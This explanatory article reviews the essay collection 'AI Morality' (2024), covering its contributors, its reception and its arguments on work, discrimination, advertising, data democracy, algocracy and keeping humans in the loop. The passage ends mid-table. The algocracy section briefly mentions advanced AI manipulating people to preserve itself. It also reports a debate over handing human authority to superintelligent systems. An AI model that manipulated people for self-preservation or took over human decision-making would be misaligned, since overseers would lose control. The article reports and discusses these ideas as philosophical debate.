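# AI Morality (2024), edited by David Edmonds: the essays, their authors and their arguments

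## The book, its editor and its contributors

David Edmonds's *AI Morality* (2024) is a collection of twenty essays on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Oxford University Press published it on 8 August 2024 as a 256-page hardback, priced at £14.99 in Britain. The essays are ten or fifteen pages long at most, and the publisher presents the book as an introduction for anyone who wonders what moral problems AI will bring. Each contributor explains an issue and then takes a side on it, so the book isn't a textbook.

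Edmonds is a Distinguished Research Fellow at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and a former BBC radio journalist. He has long explained philosophers' work to a general audience. With John Eidinow he wrote the bestseller *Wittgenstein's Poker*, and more recently he wrote a biography of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. With Nigel Warburton he makes the podcast *Philosophy Bites*, which has been downloaded more than 45 million times, and he hosts another, *Philosophy 24/7*, in which he interviews philosophers about moral and political questions. Like a podcast episode, each essay in *AI Morality* usually has one specialist discussing one problem with little introduction.

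Edmonds had already edited a similar collection, *Future Morality* (2021), in which twenty-nine philosophers discussed predictive policing, artificial wombs, cryonics and other subjects. The publisher used the phrase "philosophical task force" for both teams. In a Publishers Weekly interview about the earlier book, *Amid Radical Changes, David Edmonds Examines Future Morality*, he said that technology moves faster than people's moral intuitions. He gave the example of in vitro fertilisation, which appalled many people at first and has since helped millions become parents. He wanted readers to think early about what they would permit and what they would stop. AI was one of many topics in that collection and is the subject of the whole of *AI Morality*.

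### Contents and contributors

| Part | Chapter | Author | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Defence, Health, Law | 1 | Linda Eggert | Autonomous Weapons Systems and Human Rights |
| | 2 | Maximilian Kiener | Cyber-Risks and Medical Ethics |
| | 3 | Jonathan Pugh | Risky Business: AI and the Future of Insurance |
| | 4 | Binesh Hass | AI and Discriminatory Intent |
| II. Politics and Governance | 5 | Theodore M. Lechterman | The Perfect Politician |
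| | 6 | Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth | Collective Intelligence over Artificial Intelligence |
| III. Work and Play | 7 | Daniel Susskind | Work and Meaning: A Challenge for Economics |
| | 8 | Carissa Véliz | Losing Skills |
| | 9 | Charlotte Unruh | Benevolent Algorithmic Managers |
| | 10 | Aksel Sterri | What's Your Price? Three Cheers for Data Markets |
| | 11 | John Tasioulas | Work and Play in the Shadow of AI |
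| IV. Manipulation, Autonomy, and Algorithms | 12 | Carina Prunkl | The Silent Meddling of Algorithms |
| | 13 | Silvia Milano | Recommended! |
| | 14 | Gabriel De Marco and Tom Douglas | Do AI Systems Allow Online Advertisers to Control Others? |
| | 15 | Muriel Leuenberger | Should You Let AI Tell You Who You Are and What You Should Do? |
| | 16 | Emma Bluemke and Andrew Trask | Information Flows in the Digital Age |
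| V. Identity and Values | 17 | César Palacios-González | Robotic Persons and Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics |
| | 18 | John Zerilli | Is AI Ethics All Fluff? |
| | 19 | Peter Millican | Artificial General Intelligence: Shocks, Sentience, and Moral Status |
| | 20 | Ruth Chang | Human in the Loop! |

Chapter 14, Douglas and De Marco's *Do AI Systems Allow Online Advertisers to Control Others?* (2024), has been in the open-access library OAPEN since October 2025.

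Twenty-three people wrote the essays. David Gibney notes in Position Papers' *What will our AI-shaped future look like?* that most of them belong to either Oxford's Uehiro Centre or the university's Institute for Ethics in AI. The Uehiro Centre's page for Edmonds's *AI Morality* lists Pugh, Hass, De Marco, Douglas and Palacios-González as its own researchers. Tasioulas led the Institute when the book came out, and Chang is Oxford's Professor of Jurisprudence. Edmonds discussed the book with Eggert, Véliz and Susskind at the Oxford Literary Festival in April 2025. The event notice, Oxford Martin School's *The Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), places Eggert and Véliz at the Institute. Susskind is a research professor at King's College London and also holds a post at the Institute. Zerilli's main post is also outside Oxford, at Edinburgh Law School.

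The publisher calls the team "leading philosophers", and most of them are philosophers, but Susskind is an economist. Huang and Siddarth founded the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say over AI, and Trask founded OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

The bookseller Blackwell's still shows an earlier plan for Edmonds's collection, under the working title *Living With AI: Moral Challenges*. Like the published book, it had twenty chapters, but it divided them into six parts. Three of the planned essays were dropped: Julian Savulescu's on medicine ("Trust Me, I'm a Doctor"), Mariarosaria Taddeo's on cyber defence, and one on climate change by Taddeo and Luciano Floridi. Sterri was to have written about the market for data with Glen Weyl, but wrote that essay alone. The published book added essays by Huang and Siddarth,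 by Unruh, and by Bluemke and Trask. The publisher's description still lists the environment among the book's subjects, probably a leftover from the earlier plan, since no published chapter has it in the title.

Several authors who stayed changed their subject. Tasioulas moved from legal adjudication to work and play, and Zerilli from a chapter called "Computer says No!" to his defence of the field. Millican's chapter was to be "Ethics and Games", but in the published book he writes about artificial general intelligence. His is the only chapter with general intelligence in its title, and no title in the earlier plan mentioned it. Chang's chapter was at first called "Value-alignment". No title in the published book mentions alignment, although Lofthouse (2024), in *Off the Shelf*, a column for Oxford alumni, describes Chang's essay as about aligning machine values with human ones.

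### Edmonds's introduction

Edmonds does not claim to cover everything. The NZ Herald's review quotes him calling the book a "snapshot of the types of concerns that AI is forcing us to confront". Gibney quotes him defining AI as computing systems performing tasks "that previously would have needed human brain power". A pocket calculator also fits that definition, but Edmonds distinguishes AI by its ability to learn. Its performance improves as it takes in more information, and it finds patterns that people miss and uses them to make predictions. The NZ Herald's reviewer illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess, played itself millions of times over a few hours and then beat Stockfish, the strongest chess engine of the day.

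The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* uses "AI" more broadly than the introduction does, to include systems that do not learn. The choice of definition matters for one of Edmonds's own worries. Gill (2024), in *Book review* for the *Church Times*, reports four of them: that AI erodes personal autonomy, that algorithms have built-in bias, that nobody answers for what the machine does, and that jobs will go. The third includes two excuses, that an error was only a "blip" or, worse, that the machine is "always right", and Gill's example is the Horizon scandal. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, showed shortfalls that did not exist, and courts relied on its figures to convict hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, of theft and false accounting. Horizon did not learn, so by the introduction's definition it was ordinary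 software, and the wrong lay in how readily people in authority believed a computer. The example is still reasonable, since people may well believe a learning system even more readily, but it suggests that this particular problem is older than AI.

On autonomy, Edmonds writes that AI can "erode the self-control we have over our lives". On accountability, Gibney quotes him as saying that "algorithms can't be punished". If a society holds wrongdoers to account partly by punishing them, then handing a decision to an algorithm leaves a gap unless some person remains answerable for it. The worries Gill reports do not include human extinction, though a short review may leave things out.

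Discussing the larger risks, and what people might owe to machines, requires some terms beyond Edmonds's definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can do, rather than just one. AlphaZero was better at chess than any human but was nowhere near AGI. Alignment means getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values or intentions. This is hard because a system can follow an instruction exactly and still produce something nobody wanted. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including human extinction. An algorithm that unfairly turns down loan applicants does real harm, but not on that scale.

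The other three terms concern the machine itself. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. It differs from intelligence, since a mouse presumably has it and a chess program presumably does not. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, but kicking a car wrongs, at most, its owner. A digital mind is a possible computer-based system with its own experiences, interests or personhood. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could exist and about which of those three features would be enough to give them moral status.

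### Zerilli on whether the field is fluff

In *Will artificial intelligence transform ethics?* (2024), a conversation with the philosopher Shannon Vallor published seven months before the book, Zerilli raised the doubt that AI ethics needs specialists. He put to her a meme according to which the ethics of AI is no different from the ethics of a pencil. You shouldn't stab people with pencils or write racist things with them, and you shouldn't do the equivalent with AI. If that is all, AI ethics has no questions of its own and just applies uncontroversial answers to a new tool.

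Other critics object for nearly the opposite reason. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn finds three faults with the many ethical guidelines from companies and governments. The principles are contested or incoherent, so they are hard to apply. They exist within an industry and an education system that largely ignore ethics. And there are no consequences for breaking them. Munn's view that the principles are too disputed to be useful is hard to reconcile with the pencil view that the answers are too obvious to need experts.

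Zerilli's "Is AI Ethics All Fluff?" is the book's own reply to these doubts. Gill, who calls it "a fine article", reports its conclusion but not the argument for it: scholars in the sciences and the humanities approach AI differently, but both can contribute a good deal to the debate, not least by getting AI scientists to see that people in their discipline have to listen to ethical challenges. That conclusion addresses Munn's complaint about an industry that ignores ethics, but it is a weaker reply to the pencil comparison. Other chapters probably answer that comparison better. For instance, Lofthouse picks out a problem from Eggert's chapter on autonomous weapons: when such a weapon kills wrongly, there may be no person to blame, whereas a pencil always has someone using it.

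In January 2026, Kieron O'Hara made a legal version of the pencil objection in the University of Southampton's *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*. He points out that training an AI system on personal data without consent or some other lawful ground is already illegal, and that where the law does allow it, calling it unethical gives nobody a strong ground to act. Many other harms attributed to AI, such as carbon emissions and widening inequality, are serious but not special to AI, and he thinks guidelines written for AI are the wrong way to address them. This is a fair challenge to a book with chapters on insurance, advertising and data markets, which all have their own bodies of law. The challenge is weaker where the question is what the law ought to be, because people have to argue about that before the law exists.

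Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, partly defends the field. He separates ethics *and* AI, ethics *in* AI and ethics *of* AI, which address different questions and require different expertise, and he argues that some critics mistakenly judge one kind by the goals of another. This distinction seems to help in assessing Munn's attack. Munn may well be right about corporate codes of conduct, which are supposed to change what companies do, but his attack mostly doesn't apply to a collection of philosophical essays, which nobody expected to bind a company.

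### Reception

Reviewers generally liked the book. Gill found it "distinguished, well-priced, and timely", Lofthouse called it a tour de force, and L. Bernhardt, in the library journal *Choice*, called it a "useful little edited volume". Lofthouse's praise counts for a little less because he was writing for Oxford's own alumni about a book by mostly Oxford authors from Oxford's press. Appleyard judged it "a very good, if uneven, read" in *Planet of the Algorithms*, his review for the *Literary Review*. The publisher quotes this as "A very good ... read", omitting "if uneven".

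The criticisms are more specific than the praise. The NZ Herald's reviewer thought all the essays worth reading but found surprisingly little on who would pay for the extra leisure if AI took over most work. Gibney complained that some chapters dealt with cases too narrow or hypothetical to offer a wider philosophical lesson, and he thought one author's proposal for "data cooperatives", which would stand between the public and the companies that buy its data, wildly idealistic. He also warned that essays this topical may seem relevant on publication but dated six or twelve months later. That is surely true of chapters that rely on a forecast or on what a particular system could do in 2024. A chapter about what makes work worth doing is less likely to date, and the two essays Gibney admired most, Susskind's and Tasioulas's, are both on that subject.

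Gill, an emeritus professor of applied theology, regretted that Edmonds had not included a theologian. The omission fits Edmonds's view of moral philosophy. When Publishers Weekly asked him whether religious belief entered into *Future Morality*, he answered that moral philosophy is "essentially a secular discipline" and that few if any of his contributors deferred to theology. Readers who agree with Edmonds will not miss a theologian, but *AI Morality* is likely to leave out other outlooks too, because most of its authors come from two centres in one university.

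Intropi (2026) cites *AI Morality* as one of a limited number of edited books that present the main debates. The article, in *Review of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a different collection, which Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers edited in 2023 with authors mostly from Spanish universities. Intropi was surprised that their collection had no chapter on AI and labour markets. The part of Edmonds's book on work and play has five chapters, and no other part has more.

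## Essays on work, unfair decisions and manipulation

Tasioulas and Susskind both ask what people would lose, besides their wages, if machines took over their jobs. Tasioulas's answer is the more philosophical, and starts from a view about what makes any life go well.

### Work as a source of achievement

Philosophers have three main theories of well-being. Hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain make people better off. Desire theorists, who include many economists, hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The usual list includes knowledge, friendship, achievement, play and aesthetic experience. Tasioulas assumes that some objective-list theory is right. The assumption matters because a hedonist could say that people who lost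 their jobs and then enjoyed themselves all day at the state's expense had lost nothing.

Tasioulas thinks that a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions) could not fully make up for losing a job, because jobs provide more than an income. They also let people become excellent at something, contribute to society, belong to a community and win recognition, a list he takes from the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog. He suggests that the most basic good of work is achievement, by which he means using human powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. The harder the challenge and the more worthwhile the end, the greater the achievement. Some of the other goods follow from it. For instance, part of the value of having colleagues comes from doing something hard and useful together. Achievement also builds self-esteem, which helps the citizens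 of a democracy see each other as equals.

Tasioulas accepts that some jobs don't offer this. Some are so repetitive that the wage may be all they give, and bomb disposal is dangerous enough that people should be willing to leave it to robots. But he is wary of academics who assume that jobs requiring no degree give little scope for achievement. He thinks the trouble with those jobs is often low pay and appalling conditions. Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* argues the opposite, that work is bad and people should therefore welcome automation that hastens its end. The two disagree partly about whether work itself is bad or only the terms on which people now do it. If Tasioulas is right, better terms would remove much of what is bad about work.

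AI threatens achievement in two ways. Machines may take so many jobs that too few are left, or governments may restrict AI to save jobs. In the second case, the people doing those jobs may feel that their work is pointless, because they will know that a machine could do it just as well and far more efficiently. Tasioulas compares these workers to Soviet workers in unnecessary jobs that the state had created, and to people in what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs". This argument seems right where only the product matters, but less convincing for a nurse or a teacher, if patients and pupils care that a person is attending to them. It also leaves out jobs in which a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone, though such jobs may not last.

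Tasioulas writes that no earlier technology could have replaced human work on a comparable scale. Position Papers' *Editorial* (2024) calls this hyperbole and suggests that the axe, the plough and fire changed work more. They may have, but Tasioulas's claim is about replacing workers, and a plough still needs someone to guide it.

### Whether games could replace jobs

In a 1930 essay, John Maynard Keynes was cautiously optimistic about a jobless future and thought that people had trained themselves too much to strive and too little to enjoy. Tasioulas replies that passive enjoyment cannot fully replace achievement. He considers family life, spiritual or artistic pursuits and, most unusually, games as substitutes for work. The idea that people in a utopia would spend their time playing games goes back to Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978).

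The structure of games suits them to this role. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but a ball in a hole has no use in itself, and dropping it in by hand would defeat the purpose. In passages Gibney quotes in Position Papers, Tasioulas argues that achievement is the core value of games too, and that it lies mainly in the difficulty of the process rather than in the goal.

This gives games one clear advantage over jobs, because people still have reason to play after a better player arrives. Chess programs beat every human, and people still play chess because they want to find the moves themselves. A lawyer who learns that a machine would have won the case sooner has more reason to feel superfluous. But by Tasioulas's own definition, achievement needs a worthwhile end as well as difficulty. Games can be as difficult as anyone wants, but they offer little in the way of a worthwhile end, so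 winning them should be a lesser achievement. Tasioulas seems to agree, since the NZ Herald's reviewer reports that he doubts hitting an ace in golf compares with proving a client innocent.

Better machines therefore threaten the point of work mostly where the results matter, which means the activities that are safe from them are mostly ones whose results matter little. *All Play and No Work?*, a journal article on "existential unemployment", extends the worry to science, philosophy and art, which people value for their own sake. It presents losing such work as a harder problem to solve than automating what people do only for the results. How bad the loss would be probably depends on what the person wanted. A scientist who mainly wanted to discover something loses a lot if a machine discovers it first, while a painter who mainly wanted to paint loses much less.

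Tasioulas has another doubt about games, which is that work can bring people into contact with a physical reality that resists them. This doesn't separate work from games very well, since a climber meets more physical resistance than a tax adviser does.

### Basic income or guaranteed jobs

Susskind's *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), a working paper for the Brookings Institution, gives a fuller version of his chapter's argument, partly in the same words. He begins with the textbook model of labour supply, in which workers dislike effort and put up with it only for the wage. In public, economists say nearly the opposite. David Autor has said that work gives people's lives structure and meaning, and Daron Acemoglu that good jobs provide purpose and redistribution does not. Susskind accepts that models have to simplify, but this one leaves out any value work has beyond the wage, so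 it can't fully explain what people lose when jobs disappear. He wants economists to examine their public claims about meaning as critically as any other claim they make.

The evidence he collects is mixed. In the 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed. By 1932 three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. The villagers borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and even walked more slowly. Many later studies found that unemployment lowers well-being substantially, even after allowing for the lost income. But when a survey asked adults in seventeen advanced economies what gave their lives meaning, only a quarter mentioned their occupation. Almost 40% of people in Britain think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world.

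Susskind adds that all this evidence comes from societies built around work, so it may be a poor guide to one in which most adults have no job. Attitudes to work have varied. According to a passage he quotes, ancient Thebes barred men from office until they had spent ten years out of trade. Susskind concludes that work gives meaning to some people, but that people can find meaning without it.

He then divides a shortage of work into two problems: how people will get an income, and how they will find meaning. A basic income directly solves only the income problem. A job guarantee, under which the state funds paid work for everyone, also solves only that problem if people find the jobs meaningless. But those who think meaning depends on having a job will still prefer the guarantee, because it at least tries to replace the lost work, while those who think people would find meaning in caring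 for relatives, volunteering or hobbies will prefer a basic income. Susskind argues that people who debate these policies are often disagreeing about work and meaning without saying so. He takes no side on basic income.

Gibney is not convinced by the job guarantee, which he expects to become a bureaucratic, "quasi-Soviet make-work regime" that would give people little or no sense of meaning. Tasioulas also makes a Soviet comparison in his argument about preserved jobs, which supports Gibney's view. People will probably notice if their jobs exist only to keep them employed. But the objection applies only to useless jobs. Plenty of useful work, such as visiting lonely old people, goes undone because nobody pays for it, and a state could pay. There may be less of this work as machines improve, so a job guarantee looks more promising as a response to a partial shortage of jobs than as a plan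 for full automation.

The paper also raises a problem for liberal political philosophy. Many liberals think the state should be neutral about what makes a life good and let people choose their work. Susskind points out that this assumes the labour market offers enough jobs to choose from. If it doesn't, a government choosing between cash and guaranteed jobs can hardly avoid taking a view on whether people need to work. Tasioulas openly takes such a view in his objective list.

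Susskind also warns that AI may make the remaining jobs worse, through closer surveillance, more precise targets and less secure shifts. *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that software which assigns and monitors work can harm or improve a job, depending on what its designers tell it to optimise. Unruh's chapter is about such algorithmic managers. In related work for the Institute for the Future of Work, Unruh recommends asking workers what they prefer, as part of a process that gives them a say over the technology.

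### The 47% forecast

To show how much work is at stake, Tasioulas gives a forecast, quoted by the NZ Herald's reviewer, that computers could take over "47% of all occupations" in America within ten to twenty years. The number comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, which first circulated in 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2017. But they estimated a share of jobs, not of occupations: about 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They based this on what machines would be technically able to do, and did not try to predict how many jobs would actually be lost. Two decades from 2013 end in 2033, but a reader of a 2024 book would take "the next 10-20 years" to run into the 2040s.

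In the first of those two decades, from 2013 to 2023, the number of Americans in work grew by well over ten million. That doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, since a machine may be able to do a job long before an employer uses it for that job.

Their expectation that low-paid occupations would be the most exposed to automation has held up less well. Tasioulas adds white-collar work such as journalism and legal services to the jobs at risk, and Susskind warns that machines can already do "non-routine" tasks such as medical diagnosis. AI systems now write news reports and draft contracts, so a high salary seems to offer little protection.

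### Discrimination without a person who intends it

Hass's chapter is called "AI and Discriminatory Intent". Gill, Gibney and the NZ Herald's reviewer do not report what he concludes, but lawyers know the problem well. The American constitution's guarantee of equal protection, as the Supreme Court reads it, bars the state from discriminating intentionally but does little about policies that merely turn out worse for one group. A statistical model, unlike a bigoted official, seems to have no intentions. Stanford Law School's *A Square Peg, a Round Hole, and the Future of Antidiscrimination Law* discusses where the intent is when AI produces a decision. American law also lets people challenge some practices that look neutral but have unjustified discriminatory effects, though such effects are hard to prove for someone who cannot tell how a system reached its result.

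One of the book's examples of this difficulty is an algorithm that Chicago's police experimented with, which listed people and scored them by how likely they were to be involved in a homicide or a non-fatal shooting. Gibney describes the case without saying whose essay it comes from. It may well be Hass's, because the earlier contents list at Blackwell's calls his chapter "Predictive Policing", but that doesn't confirm it.

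If a system of this kind learns from arrest records, and the police have arrested members of one group more often for the same conduct, its scores will be unfair to that group even if it never receives anyone's race and no programmer intended the unfairness. One response is to look for intent in the officials who keep using the scores after seeing the pattern. Another is to judge the system by its effects, without requiring intent. The second response seems better suited to cases in which nobody noticed the pattern, but it requires a standard for deciding which unequal effects are unjustified.

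Insurers also sort people by predicted risk. Pugh's chapter, which had the working title "AI and the end of insurance?", is about the future of their business.

### Advertising and control

According to its abstract, Douglas and De Marco's chapter is about the large grey area between subliminal advertising, which seems wrong, and giving people accurate, balanced information about a product, which seems fine. They ask at what point influence becomes worrying and whether AI makes worrying influence more likely. They explore both questions through AI-based microtargeting, which fits advertisements to what a system has inferred about each person. The abstract does not give their answers.

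Many critics would answer yes to the question in their title. White, in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, calls this the "control argument", the claim that automated systems persuade and manipulate users in ways over which the users have little or no control. White resists the argument, partly because of evidence about how well targeted advertising works. Some of the evidence does point to small effects. In the four studies in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, researchers used generative AI to match political messages to people's personalities, which made the messages consistently but only slightly more persuasive. In a simulation based on the results, about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 rated the message above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale.

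An advertiser who sways one person in forty does not control any of them in the ordinary sense. But one voter in forty can decide a close election, so a campaign may have a lot of power over an electorate and almost none over a given voter. If so, asking whether advertisements control individuals may miss part of what is wrong with them. The study may exaggerate the effect because participants were rating messages, not voting, or understate it because the researchers used versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2 that newer models have long since surpassed.

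Prunkl's "The Silent Meddling of Algorithms" opens the part of the book on manipulation and autonomy. That part also includes Milano's "Recommended!". In related work, Milano argues that targeting isolates consumers, because people who all see different advertisements cannot compare them or look out for one another. Sterri supports markets in personal data and may have proposed the "data cooperatives" that Gibney thought unrealistic, though Gibney names no author. Bluemke and Trask write about information flows in the digital age.

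### Letting AI tell you who you are

In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, an extract from her chapter, Leuenberger considers an influence that people might welcome. An AI system with enough data could come to know someone better than they know themselves, and then suggest partners, jobs and political parties. She gives two reasons not to hand such choices over to AI.

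Her first reason is about trust. If a friend says that you should go on a date with his cousin Alex, you can consider whether he is sober, whether he knows you both well, and whether he just wants an evening away from a boring cousin. You can also ask him why he thinks you would get on. An AI system is much harder to check. Its training data may have made it biased, its owner usually keeps the algorithm secret, and even experts may not understand how it reached its output. Leuenberger also writes that people typically can't ask an AI for an explanation. This is a little dated, since chatbots now offer explanations, but a fluent explanation may not give the real reason for the advice.

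The other reason would apply even to a perfectly trustworthy system. Leuenberger follows existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre in holding that people create their identities as well as discover them. An AI can report facts about you, but you have to decide what they mean to you. She calls it a moral failure to follow an AI's advice blindly, because doing so gives up the freedom to decide and the responsibility that comes with it. Readers who doubt Sartre's radical freedom needn't accept this. People have long let parents, priests and matchmakers steer their lives, and it isn't obvious that everyone who did so failed morally.

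Leuenberger's practical worries depend less on philosophy. People who always let an AI choose their music or their candidate may forget how to choose. Gill mentions a similar worry, that a generation brought up on pocket calculators can't do mental arithmetic. He doesn't name the essay it comes from, but Véliz's "Losing Skills" is a likely source. Leuenberger sees choosing well in life as an achievement in itself, so her essay extends Tasioulas's concern to people who still have their jobs.

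She also worries that recommendations can keep people from changing. A system that shows you only what suits your profile makes you more likely to consume, think and act as the profile predicted. This is perhaps her best argument, because it undermines the evidence for trusting the system. A profile may grow more accurate because the system has learned who you are, or because it has gradually made you into the person it described, and you can't tell which from accuracy alone. Leuenberger accepts that designers could build recommendation systems to broaden people's tastes. In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, which is about chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, she similarly suggests that users should be able to adjust how agreeable the companion is.

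## Essays on letting machines decide: Lechterman and Chang

Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* asks whether a whole country should let AI choose for it, as the individuals in Leuenberger's essay do. He begins with a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, where he teaches, in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. He reads this as a strong attraction to the idea. It may also reflect a low opinion of politicians, since someone can want fewer of them without having thought much about the replacement.

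### Replacing politicians

The most modest plan is to let chatbots run for office. One called Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built another, SAM, with similar ambitions. Chatbots don't get tired, are hard to bribe, and can draw on a huge library of facts. Lechterman objects that politicians do more than answer voters' questions and draft bills, which a chatbot might manage. They also strike compromises with each other, manage staff and sit on committees. He allows that a more advanced AI agent might do all of this better than most humans, so this objection will weaken as the technology improves. In a later article, Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), he adds that voters expect politicians to feel genuine concern for them and to take responsibility for what they do, an objection that may last longer.

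The physicist César Hidalgo would instead give every citizen a personal bot that learns its owner's political views. The bots would then negotiate with one another and write the laws. The attraction is direct democracy, in which citizens decide policies themselves, without millions of people having to study every bill. A bot could also represent someone's views in far more detail than a single vote for a candidate does.

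Lechterman replies that politicians may do more than pass on other people's preferences. Many philosophers since Plato have thought of politics as an art that takes judgement and expertise, and laws may get worse if everyone has an equal say in them. Direct democracy might also favour citizens with more education and free time, whereas an elected politician has to compete for everyone's approval. In the Interaksyon article, he objects that the experts who designed the bots would have great power over the laws. Probably the only legitimate way to give them that power would be to elect them, and Hidalgo would then have replaced one kind of representative with another.

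"Data democracy" does away with the bots and maybe with voting too. The idea comes from *Future Politics* (2018) by Jamie Susskind, who is not the Daniel Susskind of the chapter on work. People's journeys, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates reveal a lot about what they want, and a central system could combine these data into a picture of public opinion more detailed and up to date than any election result. Jamie Susskind imagines politicians using this picture when they make laws. Lechterman points out that if politicians are there only to process preferences, an AI could probably do that more reliably too.

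Lechterman has three objections to data democracy. What people do online is often a poor guide to what they value, since someone who scrolls through bad news late at night may well wish they didn't. Even an accurate record of preferences would include hateful and ignorant ones, and it isn't clear that those deserve equal treatment. His most basic objection is that data democracy leaves out public debate, in which people hear each other's reasons and sometimes change their minds. Leuenberger's worry about recommendations strengthens the first objection, because if an algorithm has shaped what people watch and buy, a government guided by data on those choices is partly following the algorithm.

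### Algocracy and three defences of democracy

The last and most radical possibility is what Lechterman calls an algocracy, in which an AI rules by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It would read everything in digital form, from Confucius to restaurant menus. That record is biased, but it includes the feminist and postcolonial critics who explain how, and a truly intelligent system could correct for the bias. The AI would also know what citizens wanted and decide when that mattered. Lechterman uses algocracy as a thought experiment to test three answers to why democracy is valuable, and he isn't recommending it.

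One answer is that democracy gets good results. Democracies tend to respect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully and become prosperous. But if that is the only reason to prefer democracy, a ruler that reliably did better would be preferable. Defenders of this view can reply that present AI is biased and easy to hack, or that advanced AI might manipulate people to preserve itself. Those are reasons to delay handing over power, but Lechterman argues that if such problems were solved, a consistent defender of this view would have to accept a moral obligation to hand it over.

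Other philosophers value democracy as part of a society of equals. On their view, giving a king or an aristocracy more power than everyone else suggests that some people are wiser or matter more. Lechterman doubts that this argument rules out algocracy, because the AI would not be a member of society. It would not expect anyone to bow to it, and its rule would not make any citizen inferior to another.

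This seems too quick, because somebody would have to build the AI, maintain it and decide when to correct it, and those people would be members of society. Lechterman's own objection to Hidalgo, that the designers would hold the real power, applies equally here. An algocracy would satisfy the egalitarian only if its makers lost all control over it, and most people would find that more alarming.

The third defence is that democracy lets people see their social world as their own making. Laws made by an AI, however fair, would not be the work of the citizens, and some philosophers think citizens would reasonably feel alienated from the result. This defence holds up better, since no improvement in the AI's decisions would make them the citizens' decisions. But Lechterman says it is unclear how much this matters. Many people might give up their say in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice,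 especially if they were hungry or wrongly imprisoned under a democracy.

Lechterman concludes that if AI becomes able to secure better political outcomes, leading views in political philosophy suggest that democracy "may become obsolete", and that people who find this troubling need to put the case for democracy on stronger foundations. He does not predict that AI will get that far, or say that democracy should end if it does. In the Interaksyon article he says he would rather use AI to support human judgement, and gives the example of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that has helped trial groups reach consensus on divisive topics.

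In November 2026 the same question divided the AI industry. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Executives at Meta and OpenAI publicly opposed this view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to "surrender human free will" and called the suggestion absurd. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, and said that no gain in efficiency was worth the loss of self-determination.

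The next chapter is by Huang and Siddarth. In a separate talk, *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, Siddarth takes up the reverse of Lechterman's question, how people should govern AI. Siddarth presents collective intelligence as a set of tools and institutions for doing this, and argues that governing AI raises the same problems of power and scale as governing anything else.

### Machines that help and machines that choose

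In *Human in the Loop!*, the last essay in the book, Chang distinguishes machines that aid a decision from machines that make it. Someone torn between law and graphic design might use a career app that reports how many people with a similar psychological profile have succeeded in each. The app is an aid if the person treats those numbers as one consideration among others, but it replaces the person's decision with its own if it picks the career.

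Even a machine that only gives advice can do harm if the advice is biased and people treat it as prophecy. Partly for this reason, some technologists want to ban machines that make decisions themselves. Chang opposes a ban because no government or organisation could enforce it, certainly not worldwide, and because such machines are already in use. Social media algorithms decide what news people read, and banks' algorithms have decided for years who qualifies for a mortgage. She would rather put the effort into making these machines useful and safe.

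Both reasons are about whether a ban would work, not whether it would be wrong. A country could still forbid machines to decide a few particular matters, such as bail. Chang was once more open to a general restriction. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, an article for the *New Statesman*, Chang (2021) wrote that if AI could not be made to respect human values, the "next best thing" would be to use it only for calculation and finding patterns, and let it make none of our decisions. By the time of the essay, she seems to think it is too late for that.

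Gill takes the essay's position to be that a person must make the final decision when the matter is significant and affects vulnerable people. Chang would require less human involvement, letting machines settle the easy cases by themselves and bringing people in when a choice is hard in a special sense that she defines.

A system has a human in the loop if a person must contribute to its decision, approve it or be able to stop it. Chang describes several existing versions. A soldier may have to launch an autonomous weapon before it can act, or may have the power to abort an attack that the weapon has chosen, which some people call being "on the loop". A learning system can start out unsure of its goal and work it out by watching people or interacting with them. A person can also tell the program how much weight to give each factor. In most of these designs the person starts or stops the machine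 or supplies information it lacks, and Chang wants to give people a different role.

### What makes a choice hard

For Chang, a hard choice is between options that can be compared, although neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Usually each is better in some respects, and they are similar in value overall.

An example with invented numbers shows why ordinary software can't accommodate this. Suppose someone scores law at 8 for pay and 5 for satisfaction, and graphic design at 4 for pay and 9 for satisfaction. A program multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

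| Weight on pay | Weight on satisfaction | Law | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.0 | Law is better |
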